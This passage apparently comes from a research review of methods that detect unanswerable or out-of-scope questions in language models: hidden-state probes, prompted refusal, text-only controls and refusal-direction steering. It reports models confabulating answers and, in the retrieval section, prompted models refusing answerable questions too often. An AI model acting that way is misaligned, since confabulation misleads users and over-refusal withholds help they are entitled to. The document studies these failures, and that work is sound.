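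Leaving each answerable question out of the centroid when scoring it would remove the first effect. Using a separate set of known answerable questions would remove both effects if the average to subtract were also computed from that set. Du recommends such a reference set for practical use, but the experiment didn't test one.

Du describes the method as unsupervised because the centroid needs no examples of unanswerable questions. The ranking does not need them either, but the threshold does, because it is set halfway between the average distances of the two classes. The F1 scores therefore come from a detector that used the labels of the questions it was tested on.

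### One centroid for each type of question

A user would also need to know which centroid to use. Du found that the type of question affected the hidden states more than answerability did, with maths, facts and code forming separate groups in all three models. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* reports that the scores of many existing methods of this kind also change substantially between domains such as maths and history. A detector for mixed traffic would have to sort questions by type before scoring them, and a question sorted into the wrong type could be flagged by mistake.

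For example, the same 19 of 50 unanswerable maths questions were closer to the factual centroid than to the maths centroid in all three models. They involved extreme or infinite objects, such as the largest prime, totals without end, and quantities that Du considered unknown. Du treats the agreement between models as evidence that the score reflects the question's structure rather than one model's quirks. That seems right, but structure includes wording. Many of these questions replace a number with a phrase, which could make them resemble factual questions even if a model did not detect that they were impossible. Du says that unusual wording remains a possible explanation.

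The lack of a signal on factual questions is also less certain than it sounds. Du argues that ten pairs were enough because the maths effect was already significant with ten, but this shows only that ten pairs can reveal an effect as large as the one on maths. A test with ten pairs could easily miss a weaker effect, and a trained probe might find a signal that distance from a single centroid doesn't capture.

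### What the models wrote

Du also read Llama's and Qwen's responses to the first 20 unanswerable maths questions and sorted them by hand.

| Model | Refusals | Partial answers | Confabulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Qwen | 7 | 3 | 10 |

Both models confabulated on half of the questions. AbstentionBench's broader definition counts partial answers as abstentions, so under it each model abstained on the other half. A detector that recognised every abstention with no false alarms would have an AUROC of 0.75, well above the keyword list's 0.63 for Llama, although the list's score comes from all 50 pairs. A better text-based detector could therefore close some of the gap with hidden states, but it could not catch the ten confabulations if they contained no sign of doubt.

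Du concludes that distance from the centroid predicts behaviour within each model, but the evidence is thin. Llama refused none of the four questions with a distance above 1.2, but it refused 5 of the 20 questions overall, so four chosen at random would include no refusals 28% of the time. Qwen, by contrast, refused its two most distant questions, which asked for the next prime after the largest prime and for the value of π for a square, but the remaining five questions it refused were close to the other maths questions.

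Those two questions were also the most distant in Llama, which did not refuse them, so models can respond quite differently after similar hidden-state scores. Du suggests that training determines how the models respond to the signal, but the experiment didn't compare models before and after that training. One person labelled the responses, but none of Mistral's.

### Which layer has the largest gap?

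The main results use the final layer, but Du also measured the gap at every layer on the original 20 maths pairs. The gap peaked at 0.98 to 1.09, at layer 2 in Llama, layer 4 in Mistral and layer 5 in Qwen, and had fallen to 0.44–0.48 by the final layer. It narrowed because the answerable questions moved away from the centroid, while the unanswerable questions stayed far from the centroid at every layer.

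Du suggests that early layers could make better detectors, but the gap alone doesn't show this, because AUROC also depends on how widely each class spreads, and Du reports AUROC only for the final layer. The peak may come so early because the method averages over all the question's tokens, and at layer 2 that average still depends heavily on the individual words. Du and Hu used the last token instead, and in a small sweep of three models their probes worked best in the middle layers.

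### Questions with doubtful labels

One doubtful label mentioned earlier is for a question that asks for 17 times the current number of Jupiter's moons. As of April 2026 astronomers knew of 115, so the answer was 1,955. A model trained in 2024 would probably have used the count of 95 from that time and answered 1,615. Giving an outdated answer is a different failure from inventing a value for the logarithm of 10 to base 1, which doesn't exist. Du's set also asks for the current number of active volcanoes, and a reasonable response to that is an estimate with a date.

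If 5 of the 29 maths questions that Qwen failed to refuse were answerable, the refusal baseline's recall would rise from 21/50 (0.42) to 21/45 (0.47). For their later study, Du and Hu built a set of 800 maths pairs that leaves out real-world quantities, 0⁰ and questions about the largest prime, because they considered these answerable under standard conventions.

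## Which signal wins on out-of-scope requests?

Most of Du's unanswerable questions have no answer anywhere, but another system might be able to answer an out-of-scope request. A detector therefore has to compare the request with what this system contains. Three common kinds of assistant illustrate this.

A database assistant translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and runs the result. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) uses OncoMX, a cancer database with 106 columns. None of the columns stores protein structures, so the assistant cannot answer a request for the 3D structure of the EGFR protein.

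A document assistant answers from a supplied text. One news article used in *RAG-ConfusionQA* (Peng, Nian and colleagues, 2024) lists injured American football players before a round of games. A reader might ask who won the Minnesota Vikings' game against the Houston Texans, but the article doesn't contain the answer because it was published before the game.

A service assistant sorts each message into one of a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request it can handle. HINT3 contains real messages to three company chatbots, for a mattress shop, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming service. Each chatbot has 21 to 57 intents, and a message that fits none of them is out of scope.

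In all three cases, the developer can put the scope in the prompt, as a list of columns, a document or a list of intents, but this description can be incomplete. Saxer and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to reply "unanswerable question" when it should not write a query, and tested it on ten questions in each of eight categories. With worked examples in the prompt, it flagged nearly all the requests for missing columns. It flagged at most five of the ten that depended on missing values, such as one about Martian cancer tissues, because a list of columns doesn't show which values they hold. It flagged at most three of the ten that could refer to more than one column.

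Written rules alone caught 37% of the 80 questions, and adding examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions raised this to almost 80%. The unanswerable examples for each question were the most similar of the other 79 test questions, so a developer without such close examples should expect a lower rate.

### SQL that runs and gives the wrong answer

If a sales table has a column for gross profit but none for revenue, a model asked for revenue may write a query for gross profit instead. The database will run it without an error, and the user will get a plausible number that answers a different question. *LatentRefusal* tries to prevent this by deciding whether to answer before the model writes any SQL. Sampling several queries and checking whether they agree is awkward here, because two queries can look different and return the same result. Checking agreement may therefore require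 running the queries, when the aim is to decide before any are written.

Databases are also difficult for a probe because most of the prompt describes tables, and the relevant clue may be one missing column. The probe in *LatentRefusal* therefore takes the hidden states of all the tokens at one layer of the language model and passes them through a small four-layer network. Each layer of this network mixes information between tokens and then applies a gate, which computes two lists of numbers from each token's state and multiplies them item by item. A value near zero in one list suppresses the matching value in the other, so the network can learn to suppress irrelevant parts of the database description. The probe then averages over the tokens and outputs a probability that the question is answerable. The system refuses if this probability falls below a threshold.

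The study used four datasets, with a separate probe and 300 test questions for each:

- TriageSQL contains database questions, here with a medical focus.
- MD-Enterprise is a private Chinese dataset covering six business areas, including stocks and loans.
- AMBROSIA pairs clear database questions with ambiguous ones.
- SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and involves no SQL.

The table gives F1 scores as percentages. All the methods except the last used Qwen-3-8B. SAPLMA is an earlier probe, a small neural network that reads only the last token.

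| Method | TriageSQL | MD-Enterprise | AMBROSIA | SQuAD 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 66.6 | 72.7 | 58.0 | 82.4 | 70.0 |
| P(True) | 56.3 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 87.4 | 68.0 |
| SAPLMA | 82.6 | 97.8 | 81.2 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| *LatentRefusal* | 87.1 | 98.8 | 80.9 | 88.6 | 88.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, prompted to refuse | 77.8 | 97.2 | 70.3 | 87.4 | 83.2 |

### Is the comparison with prompting fair?

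The gated probe beats prompted refusal by 5.6 points on average, but almost all of that lead comes from AMBROSIA and TriageSQL. On the other two datasets the gaps are 1.2 and 1.6 points, too small to mean much with 300 questions.

The probe also learned from labelled examples from each dataset, while DeepSeek-Chat got instructions but no examples. DeepSeek-Chat is also a different model from Qwen. The gap could come from the training, the model or the signal, and the study didn't test a prompted Qwen, which would have helped separate them. The 80-question test by Saxer and colleagues suggests that examples matter a lot, since they roughly doubled recall without any change to the model.

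Hidden states alone don't explain the lead either. A linear probe scored 70.4 on TriageSQL, below prompting at 77.8. *LatentRefusal* concludes that the task needs a non-linear probe, but if the linear probe averaged over the whole prompt, as the full probe does, the long database description may have diluted the relevant signal. The full probe's F1 varied only from 85.4 to 87.1 across five layers, including the earliest one tried. That probe has 19 million parameters and reads every token, so it may itself be finding some of the mismatches between question and database.

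The 18.8-point lead over semantic entropy is less impressive than it sounds. Semantic entropy scored 66.6 on TriageSQL with Qwen and 66.7 with Llama-3.1-8B, about the score it would get by flagging every question in a balanced test set, so it may have flagged nearly everything. The study also compared sampled queries by their syntax and notes that this may understate what semantic entropy can do. On SQuAD, where the answers are ordinary text, semantic entropy scored 82.4.

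TriageSQL appears to be balanced. *LatentRefusal* reports an accuracy of 85.0%, a precision of 77.2% and a recall of 99.8% for the probe's best layer. These figures are consistent only if about half the questions are in the positive class. They also imply that the probe misclassified about 30% of the negative class.

The paper doesn't clearly state which class is positive, and this changes what the result means. If unanswerable questions are the positive class, the probe caught nearly all of them but wrongly refused 30% of answerable ones. If answerable questions are the positive class, it let nearly all of them through, along with 30% of the unanswerable ones. The paper describes the task as refusal detection, which suggests the first reading, but it labels answerable questions 1 when training the probe, which suggests the second.

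Saxer and colleagues cite a study of a commercial database assistant in which 20% of users' questions were problematic. At that rate, only about 45% of the probe's refusals would be correct under the first reading. Under the second, nearly all would be correct, but almost a third of the problematic questions would produce SQL. A developer would need to know which reading is correct, because a bank might accept the mistaken refusals, while a shop might accept answers to some problematic questions.

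The probe also has trouble with the kind of mistake it was built to stop, such as when columns have similar meanings. The paper gives revenue and gross profit as an example.

### How long does each method take?

*LatentRefusal* reports these times for Qwen-3-8B on one A100, a data-centre chip.

| Method | Passes through the model | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 520 |
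| Eigenscore, the spread of hidden states over samples | 5 or 10 | 259 or 517 |
| CCS, a probe trained without labels | 2 | 100 |
| P(True) | 1 | 53 |
| SAPLMA | 1 | 53 |
| TSV and HaloScope, two other hidden-state methods | 1 | 52 and 50 |
| *LatentRefusal* | 1 | 54 |

The paper's text gives 740 milliseconds for semantic entropy and describes the probe as 13.7 times faster, but the figures in its table give a ratio of 9.6. Even 740 milliseconds may be too low. The table allows 52 milliseconds per sample, about the time of one pass over the prompt, but writing a query takes another pass for every token. However, a server can draw samples in parallel, so the user need not wait ten times as long as for one sample.

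The probe itself adds only 2 to 3 milliseconds. In a working financial assistant on a consumer graphics card, the complete check took about 467 milliseconds whether or not the system refused, which is fast enough for a chatbot but much slower than 54 milliseconds.

### Documents that omit the answer

Peng and colleagues later renamed their benchmark ELOQ. To build it, they took 2,000 news articles and had GPT-4o-mini list the claims in each. They hid some claims, asked the model to guess what was missing, and kept the guesses that the article didn't support. The model then turned these guesses into questions that sound as if the article should answer them.

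Peng and colleagues counted how often a model's response made clear that the article did not contain the answer. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.3 70B did so for 71% of the out-of-scope questions, and GPT-3.5 for 14%. Adding two worked examples raised these rates to 82% and 62%. A prompt to reason step by step raised Llama's rate to 92%, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the larger models' reasoning ability. But that prompt, unlike the basic one, also told the model to state explicitly when the article did not contain the answer, and this instruction could account for much of the gain.

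For detection, they appended an unused token to the prompt and trained a small neural network on that token's hidden state at the final layer. With each of the three models they tried, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, this classifier was more accurate than asking the same model for a verdict. The classifier on the 3-billion-parameter model was about as accurate as the verdicts of Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini. But the verdict prompt was a weak baseline, because it asked whether the question mentioned people, places or other entities that were absent from the document. If a document mentions the Vikings' game but not who won, a question about the winner is out of scope but introduces no new entity, so a model could correctly answer "no" to that prompt and still miss it.

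These results are from 2024, on models that are now outdated. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test on 16 newer models. They paired each question with three sets of five documents: one with the answer, one without it, and one with two conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so that a model couldn't rely on memory. They then tested whether a linear probe on the last token could tell the three cases apart. Guessing would score 0.33.

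The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91. Most prompted models scored near 0.33, often because they answered everything. A classifier that used only the words of the question and documents scored 0.356, so simple differences in vocabulary don't explain the probes' scores. The next table covers the three models that followed prompts best. Its middle columns give the share of each kind of case that the method classified correctly. In those columns, the figures for prompted models are averages over four prompts.

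| Model | Answer missing: prompts / probe | Answer present: prompts / probe | All cases: best prompt / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.82 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.89 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.67 / 0.90 |

Prompting matched the probe on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the group. It also caught slightly more missing answers than the probe for two of the three models. One of these was OLMo, which, when prompted, correctly handled only 41% of the cases where the answer was present. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) also found that models with retrieved documents refuse too often, and improved their answers by combining refusal training with a measure of uncertainty.

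The probe is therefore most useful when a model ignores instructions to refuse or refuses too often because of them. For a model that handles such instructions well, the probe may add little except a decision made earlier and with less compute. It also needs a stable prompt, since accuracy fell when the question came before the documents instead of after them, and when the number of documents grew. But probes still reached 0.84 to 0.92 on RAGTruth, a separate dataset they were not trained on.

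### Fixed lists of intents

A service assistant can fail on an ordinary request by rejecting it or by choosing the wrong intent. In *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024) found that prompted models were poor at rejecting out-of-scope messages, and got worse as the intents became broader or more numerous. They then split the task into two steps. First, Mistral-7B has to choose an intent, with no option to reject the message. The program then compares the hidden state of the message's last prompt token with those of training examples for that intent, and rejects the message if the average similarity is too low. The second step took about 300 milliseconds.

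In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a small, fast classifier chooses an intent for every message. A second program tries to reconstruct the classifier's representation of the message from those of the training examples and measures the error. If the error is large, the message goes to Llama 3.1-8B, which sees the three most likely intents and picks one or rejects them all. The researchers fine-tuned Llama for this, using ordinary messages paired with three wrong intents as examples of what to reject.

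The table compares the three methods on HINT3. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the accuracy each method would have if one message in five were out of scope.

| Chatbot | Method | Out-of-scope recall | In-scope accuracy | Accuracy at one in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | Prompted Mistral-7B | 0.465 | 0.842 | 0.77 |
| | Two steps | 0.715 | 0.767 | 0.76 |
| | Routing | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.78 |
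| Supplements | Prompted Mistral-7B | 0.376 | 0.863 | 0.77 |
| | Two steps | 0.782 | 0.736 | 0.75 |
| | Routing | 0.744 | 0.830 | 0.81 |
| Gaming | Prompted Mistral-7B | 0.205 | 0.689 | 0.59 |
| | Two steps | 0.950 | 0.411 | 0.52 |
| | Routing | 0.748 | 0.557 | 0.60 |

The two-step method raised recall on all three chatbots, and Arora and colleagues report large gains in overall accuracy, such as from 0.357 to 0.780 on the gaming chatbot. But about 68% of the gaming test messages are out of scope, so a method that rejects almost everything scores well. If one in five messages were out of scope, the two-step method would be less accurate than the original prompt on every chatbot. A different threshold would change this result, and a company that badly wants to avoid wrong actions might still prefer the two-step method.

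Routing works better, mainly because of fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, its average F1 was at most 0.628, compared with 0.752 for the two-step method and 0.761 for the fine-tuned version. Sending every message to the fine-tuned model gave 0.757, so the router's main benefit is speed. The time saved can be large, because Arora and colleagues measured a typical response time of 0.03 seconds for a small classifier and 1.7 seconds for Claude 3 Haiku.

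A router also limits recall, since the small classifier cannot reject a message that never reaches the large model. On the supplements chatbot, between 70% and 96% of out-of-scope messages reached it, depending on the threshold. Detection is harder on real traffic. Zaera and colleagues labelled 6,492 messages from their company's assistant and sent all of them to the large model. Fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 0.40 to 0.70, but precision stayed at 0.51, so the assistant should have handled about half of the rejected messages.

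Detecting out-of-scope requests may not require a large model when the list of intents is fixed. *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines two small text encoders with a classifier of 1.5 million trainable parameters and sets one threshold using only in-scope messages. Its reported out-of-scope F1 scores are 8% to 20% higher than those of recent specialised methods. *Navigating the Unknown* (2025) keeps a large model but, like the router, relies on a small classifier for the familiar intents.

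## Does the detector read the model or the wording?

Huq and colleagues checked whether vocabulary could explain their probes' scores, and found that a classifier given only the words did little better than guessing. Many probe studies omit this check. Hidden states contain plenty of information about the text. If a dataset's unanswerable questions tend to use different words from its answerable ones, a probe can therefore score well by responding to those words, even if the model has not detected that a question has no answer.

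SelfAware illustrates this problem. Its unanswerable questions include "Do you like to go to the mountains?", while its answerable questions have factual answers. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that this question gets the same label for a small model, a large model and a person, however much each knows about mountains. Anyone who understands the question can label it without knowing anything about the model.

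The usual control is a classifier that gets only the text of the question. The simplest version fits a logistic regression to a bag of words, which records how often each word appears and ignores word order. This classifier could learn that "you" is more common in unanswerable questions, but it can't learn that leopards lack wings unless the training questions happen to pair those words with the right label.

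Even a user who only wants correct flags has reason to care where the signal comes from. A bag-of-words classifier takes far less compute than a probe and also works with commercial models that hide their internals, so a probe has to beat it to be worth using. A detector that depends on wording will also fail when the wording changes, for example from a question about mountains to max([]).

### The same signals on SelfAware and CREPE

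Wagner ran this control on SelfAware, using 150 questions of each kind for most models and holding back half for testing. Probes on five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. The bag-of-words classifier reached 0.87 without using a language model.

*CREPE* gives a classifier fewer such clues because all its questions, with or without false premises, come from one Reddit forum and from consecutive periods. Wagner took 500 questions with false premises and 500 without, and again tested the classifier on half of them. The table shows the range over the five models.

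| Signal | AUROC, SelfAware | AUROC, *CREPE* |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(IK), from a yes/no prompt | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Hidden states, logistic probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference of means | – | 0.74–0.78 |

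The probe loses most of its high SelfAware score on *CREPE*, but it still beats the bag of words for every model. With about 250 test questions of each kind, the 95% interval for an AUROC of 0.70 is roughly 0.65 to 0.75 by a standard approximation, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Answer confidence was close to useless on *CREPE* because the models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B's average probability that a question was sound was 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises. Qwen2.5-3B classified nearly every question as sound and scored below chance.

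The bag-of-words score of 0.59 is better read as a minimum for what a classifier can achieve from text alone. Wagner treats it as an upper bound on what surface features can explain, but a classifier that used word order or world knowledge might well beat it.

Wagner also trained the SelfAware probe without the answerable questions that the model had got wrong. The probe still separated those questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, so it isn't just predicting whether the model will be right. But it could still be relying on wording, because the answerable questions the model gets wrong come from the same sources as the ones it gets right, and a bag-of-words classifier would probably group them together too.

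### Transfer to differently worded questions

Testing a probe on questions with different wording is more informative. Wagner's SelfAware probes scored 0.65 to 0.70 on *CREPE*, not far below probes trained on *CREPE* itself. Part of what the probes learned from philosophical questions seems to apply to false premises too. Wagner doesn't report how a bag-of-words model trained on SelfAware scores on *CREPE*, which would be a useful comparison.

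A second test used one template to generate factual questions about well-known and invented countries. The SelfAware probe for Gemma 2 2B scored 0.76 on these questions, and a probe trained on them scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Ordinary answer confidence did better than either probe, at 0.90, because the model was less confident about the invented countries. Confidence can evidently detect questions about invented countries but still miss false premises in questions that real people write.

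Wagner also compared real countries that are familiar to a model with ones that probably aren't, such as Nauru and Comoros. On questions about capitals, a detector built from hidden states scored 0.98 for Gemma and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-3B, while output uncertainty scored 0.55 and 0.52. The Gemma detector still scored 0.96 on 30 groups of countries matched by population. The wording is well controlled, but the labels now mark whether a country is familiar to the model. Comoros has a capital, so these scores measure how well gaps in a model's knowledge can be detected and are little evidence about questions without an answer.

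### Text can also predict a model's mistakes

A text-only classifier can predict better than chance whether a particular model will answer correctly, even though that depends on what the model knows. Seo and colleagues used a text encoder of 22.7 million parameters, with no access to Llama 3 8B, to predict Llama's errors, and it reached AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets. Topic is one reason this works. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a classifier can predict many of its errors by sorting questions into subjects. Question type is another reason, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are only two options.

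On the ParaRel dataset, the text encoder scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's hidden states scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that no topic appeared in both training and testing, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70, and the probe's lead roughly doubled. On the same split, Llama's confidence, measured after it was told to answer in one word, scored 0.73, higher than the probe.

A classifier can also rely on dates in the questions. Studies of correctness often compare famous older facts with events after a model's training cutoff, the point at which its training data end. The model usually gets the old facts right and the new ones wrong, so a classifier that has only learned to detect recent dates such as "2025" can appear to predict correctness.

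For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei built a dataset called ConfabQA to separate the two. Its 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 488 are about later events, and 153 are about obscure older facts that the model probably met in training but is likely to get wrong. One of the obscure questions is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Rod Steiger won, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

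Kazei compared each probe with four classifiers that had no access to hidden states. One used the words of the question. Another used numerical features such as its length and the year it mentions, and the remaining two added its subject and its difficulty category. The margin is the probe's accuracy minus the best classifier's accuracy, in percentage points before rounding.

| What the classifier predicts | Model | Best control | Probe | Margin |
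|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response is a refusal or a wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 67.6% | 83.9% | +16.3 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 93.6% | 95.8% | +2.2 |
| Whether the answer is correct | Qwen3-1.7B | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 88.0% | 89.7% | +1.7 |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 91.8% | 94.3% | +2.4 |

The hidden states added only about two points of accuracy in predicting whether an answer was correct. Without the controls, the accuracy of 82% to 94% would look like good evidence that these models have an internal signal of when they are right.

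The probes added more when the task was to tell refusals from wrong answers, at least for Qwen and Gemma. Llama's margin was within the variation between test splits. Llama refused 97.5% of the later questions that it failed to answer correctly, so the date alone nearly determined whether it refused. Its refusal probe beat the controls by 18 points on PopQA and 25 points on TriviaQA, two datasets of general factual questions.

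Llama's correctness probe also did much better on those datasets, with margins of 25 and 21 points, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than Llama 3.2 3B and had a margin of only 6 points on PopQA. Kazei suggests the cause is a training stage that taught Llama to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Llama's correctness probes also transferred between the three datasets, keeping 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common class, while the transferred probes for Gemma and Qwen did worse on average than that guess. Whether a study of just one of these models found anything in the hidden states beyond the question could therefore have depended on which model it used.

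The exact margins are uncertain. When a second grader with web search relabelled Qwen's answers, the refusal probe's lead over prediction from the question's words fell from 7.7 points to 3.9. An automated check of the 400 unverified answers about later events flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous.

### A refusal probe predicts the first word

Nearly all of Qwen's refusals begin with something like "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei converted the probe's direction into a score for every word in Qwen's vocabulary, and the ten highest-scoring words were all versions of "as". This is unsurprising because the model computes its first word directly from the final-layer state that the probe uses.

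So this probe does pick up something about the model that the question's text doesn't reveal. But it is seriously limited as a detector of questions the model shouldn't answer, because it learns to flag questions the model is about to refuse and not to flag confabulations. The refusal baseline would catch those refusals anyway once the model had responded. The probe is faster, but it should miss much the same questions.

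Kazei then added the direction to Qwen's hidden state once, just before the first word, to see whether this would turn wrong answers into refusals. Each row of the table covers 30 questions. Push sizes are relative to the average length of the hidden state, and negative values push away from refusal.

| Original response | Outcome | −1.2 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opens like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 50% | 97% | 100% |
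| Wrong answer | Full response is a refusal | 10% | 0% | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| Refusal | Full response is a refusal | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct answer | Full response is correct | 93% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 53% |

A strong enough push made almost every response open like a refusal, but most then gave an answer anyway. For example, when asked who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), Qwen originally named Luis Llosa. After the push, it began with "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

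Forcing Qwen to start its answer with "As", without changing its hidden state, produced refusals on 37% of the same questions. The push therefore seems to have done little more than set the first word. Pushing the other way turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing a refusal rarely revealed a correct answer.

Gemma was easier to push toward refusal. The share of originally wrong answers that became refusals rose from 0% to 87%, but only with a push about six times as long as its hidden state. Pushes no longer than the hidden state turned 30% to 40% of those answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama gave only 12 wrong answers on the later questions, too few for a clear result.

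### Detectors that fail on new data

A shortcut can go unnoticed as long as the test data contain it too. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found one in RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses in which people marked unsupported claims. The dataset mixes question answering, summaries, and descriptions of businesses written from structured data. For Llama 2 7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained unsupported claims, compared with about half of the other responses.

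The researchers wrote a rule that flagged every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, while three published detectors based on the model's internals scored 0.70 to 0.75. One of these, ReDeEP, scored 0.73 on the whole dataset but only 0.40 to 0.64 within each task. Its overall score could be higher because telling the tasks apart is enough to rank many pairs of positive and negative examples correctly.

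Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. A logistic probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and the others scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These detectors predict whether a response is wrong or unsupported, so the result doesn't carry over directly to unanswerable questions. Kamiński and colleagues' answerability probes did transfer between SQuAD and MuSiQue, though those two datasets are much more alike than SQuAD and RAGTruth as a whole.

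Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, saw a similar drop when they used the activity of individual neurons to predict errors. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 between domains. They conclude that different neurons are involved in errors about different kinds of knowledge. But their six domains, which range from trivia to finding security flaws in code, differ in task format as well as subject, so format may explain some of the drop.

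A shared signal can exist even when probes fail to transfer. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for true and false statements on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on, but a probe trained on one form of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of statement, so it tended to rank true and false statements backwards. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a common direction exists. That experiment can't show whether the direction would work on a dataset left out of training.

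A signal that goes beyond surface wording can also come from a model that didn't write the answer. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave documents, questions and finished responses to a separate "observer" model and trained a probe on its hidden states. With four different observers, the probe scored 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth. It also scored 0.77 to 0.88 within each of the three tasks, so the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found can't fully explain these scores. When asked for a verdict, the same observers scored at most 0.73.

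An observer model's hidden states reflect its interpretation of the text and can't directly show what happened inside the model that wrote the response. That interpretation may be enough to detect a question like max([]), whose label is the same for every model. An open model could perhaps screen questions for a commercial model whose internals are inaccessible, although Rathmayr and colleagues tested finished responses, not questions alone.

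### Designing a fair test

Matched pairs remove differences in topic and length, but their wording can still reveal which question is unanswerable. Du's maths set pairs a question about the 6th Fibonacci number with one about the last Fibonacci number. If enough of the unanswerable questions contain "last" or "largest", a bag-of-words classifier can learn to flag those words. Adding answerable questions such as "What is the last prime below 100?" would break the link between those words and unanswerability.

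Both questions in a pair should also go into the same split, either training or test. Otherwise, a bag-of-words classifier trained on divmod(10, 3) as an answerable question will tend to label divmod(10, 0) answerable too, because the two share most of their text. This control could then score below chance, which would make the probe look better by comparison.

Correcting for wording afterwards may be impossible if each class comes from its own source. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied probes that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when they removed the information in the hidden states that was predictable from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They conclude that the probes had detected only format. But each type of reasoning came from its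 own benchmark, so removing information about the source would also have removed information about the type of reasoning, whatever the hidden states contained. Determining whether a probe detects the class or the wording requires a dataset in which every source includes both classes.

The text-only control should be as strong as researchers can make it and use the same labels and data splits as the probe. It is needed even when the labels come from a model's hidden states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report on their own internal states, and found that classifiers given only the input predicted the labels just as well.

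*Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a request requires, and included 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording as a demanding control. The probes for Llama 3.1 8B were right about the targeted property 79% of the time. A classifier based on short word sequences and another based on sentence embeddings, which represent a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, were both right about 62% of the time.

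The last requirement is to test on a dataset that played no part in choosing the probe, its layer or its threshold. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend this even for methods that need no training, because these often have settings to tune. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned for Dolly, and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth. The text-only control should be tested on the same new dataset, since wording clues sometimes transfer too.

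Huq and colleagues came close to meeting all these conditions for questions about documents, using matched sets of documents, a text-only control and an unseen dataset. The nearest equivalent for questions without documents is Wagner's test of transfer from SelfAware to *CREPE*.

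## Why do models answer what they internally mark as unanswerable?

A model that confidently gives 0 for max([]) may have failed in one of two ways, which Du and Hu call encoding failure and routing failure. In an encoding failure, the model's hidden states contain no sign that the question is unanswerable. In a routing failure, they contain such a sign, but it doesn't change the response. A probe on hidden states can catch routing failures but not encoding failures, because in those there is no sign to detect.

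### A direction for impossible questions

Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 800 matched pairs of maths questions and 800 pairs about Python. The impossible questions include arcsin(2), the inverse of a matrix that has none, and int('abc'). Their detector reads the last token's hidden state at one layer, before the model writes anything:

1. Find the 100 directions along which the answerable training questions vary most, and remove them from every hidden state.
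2. In what remains, subtract the average for answerable questions from the average for impossible ones. The result is the recognition direction.
3. Score a new question by the cosine between what remains of its hidden state and this direction.

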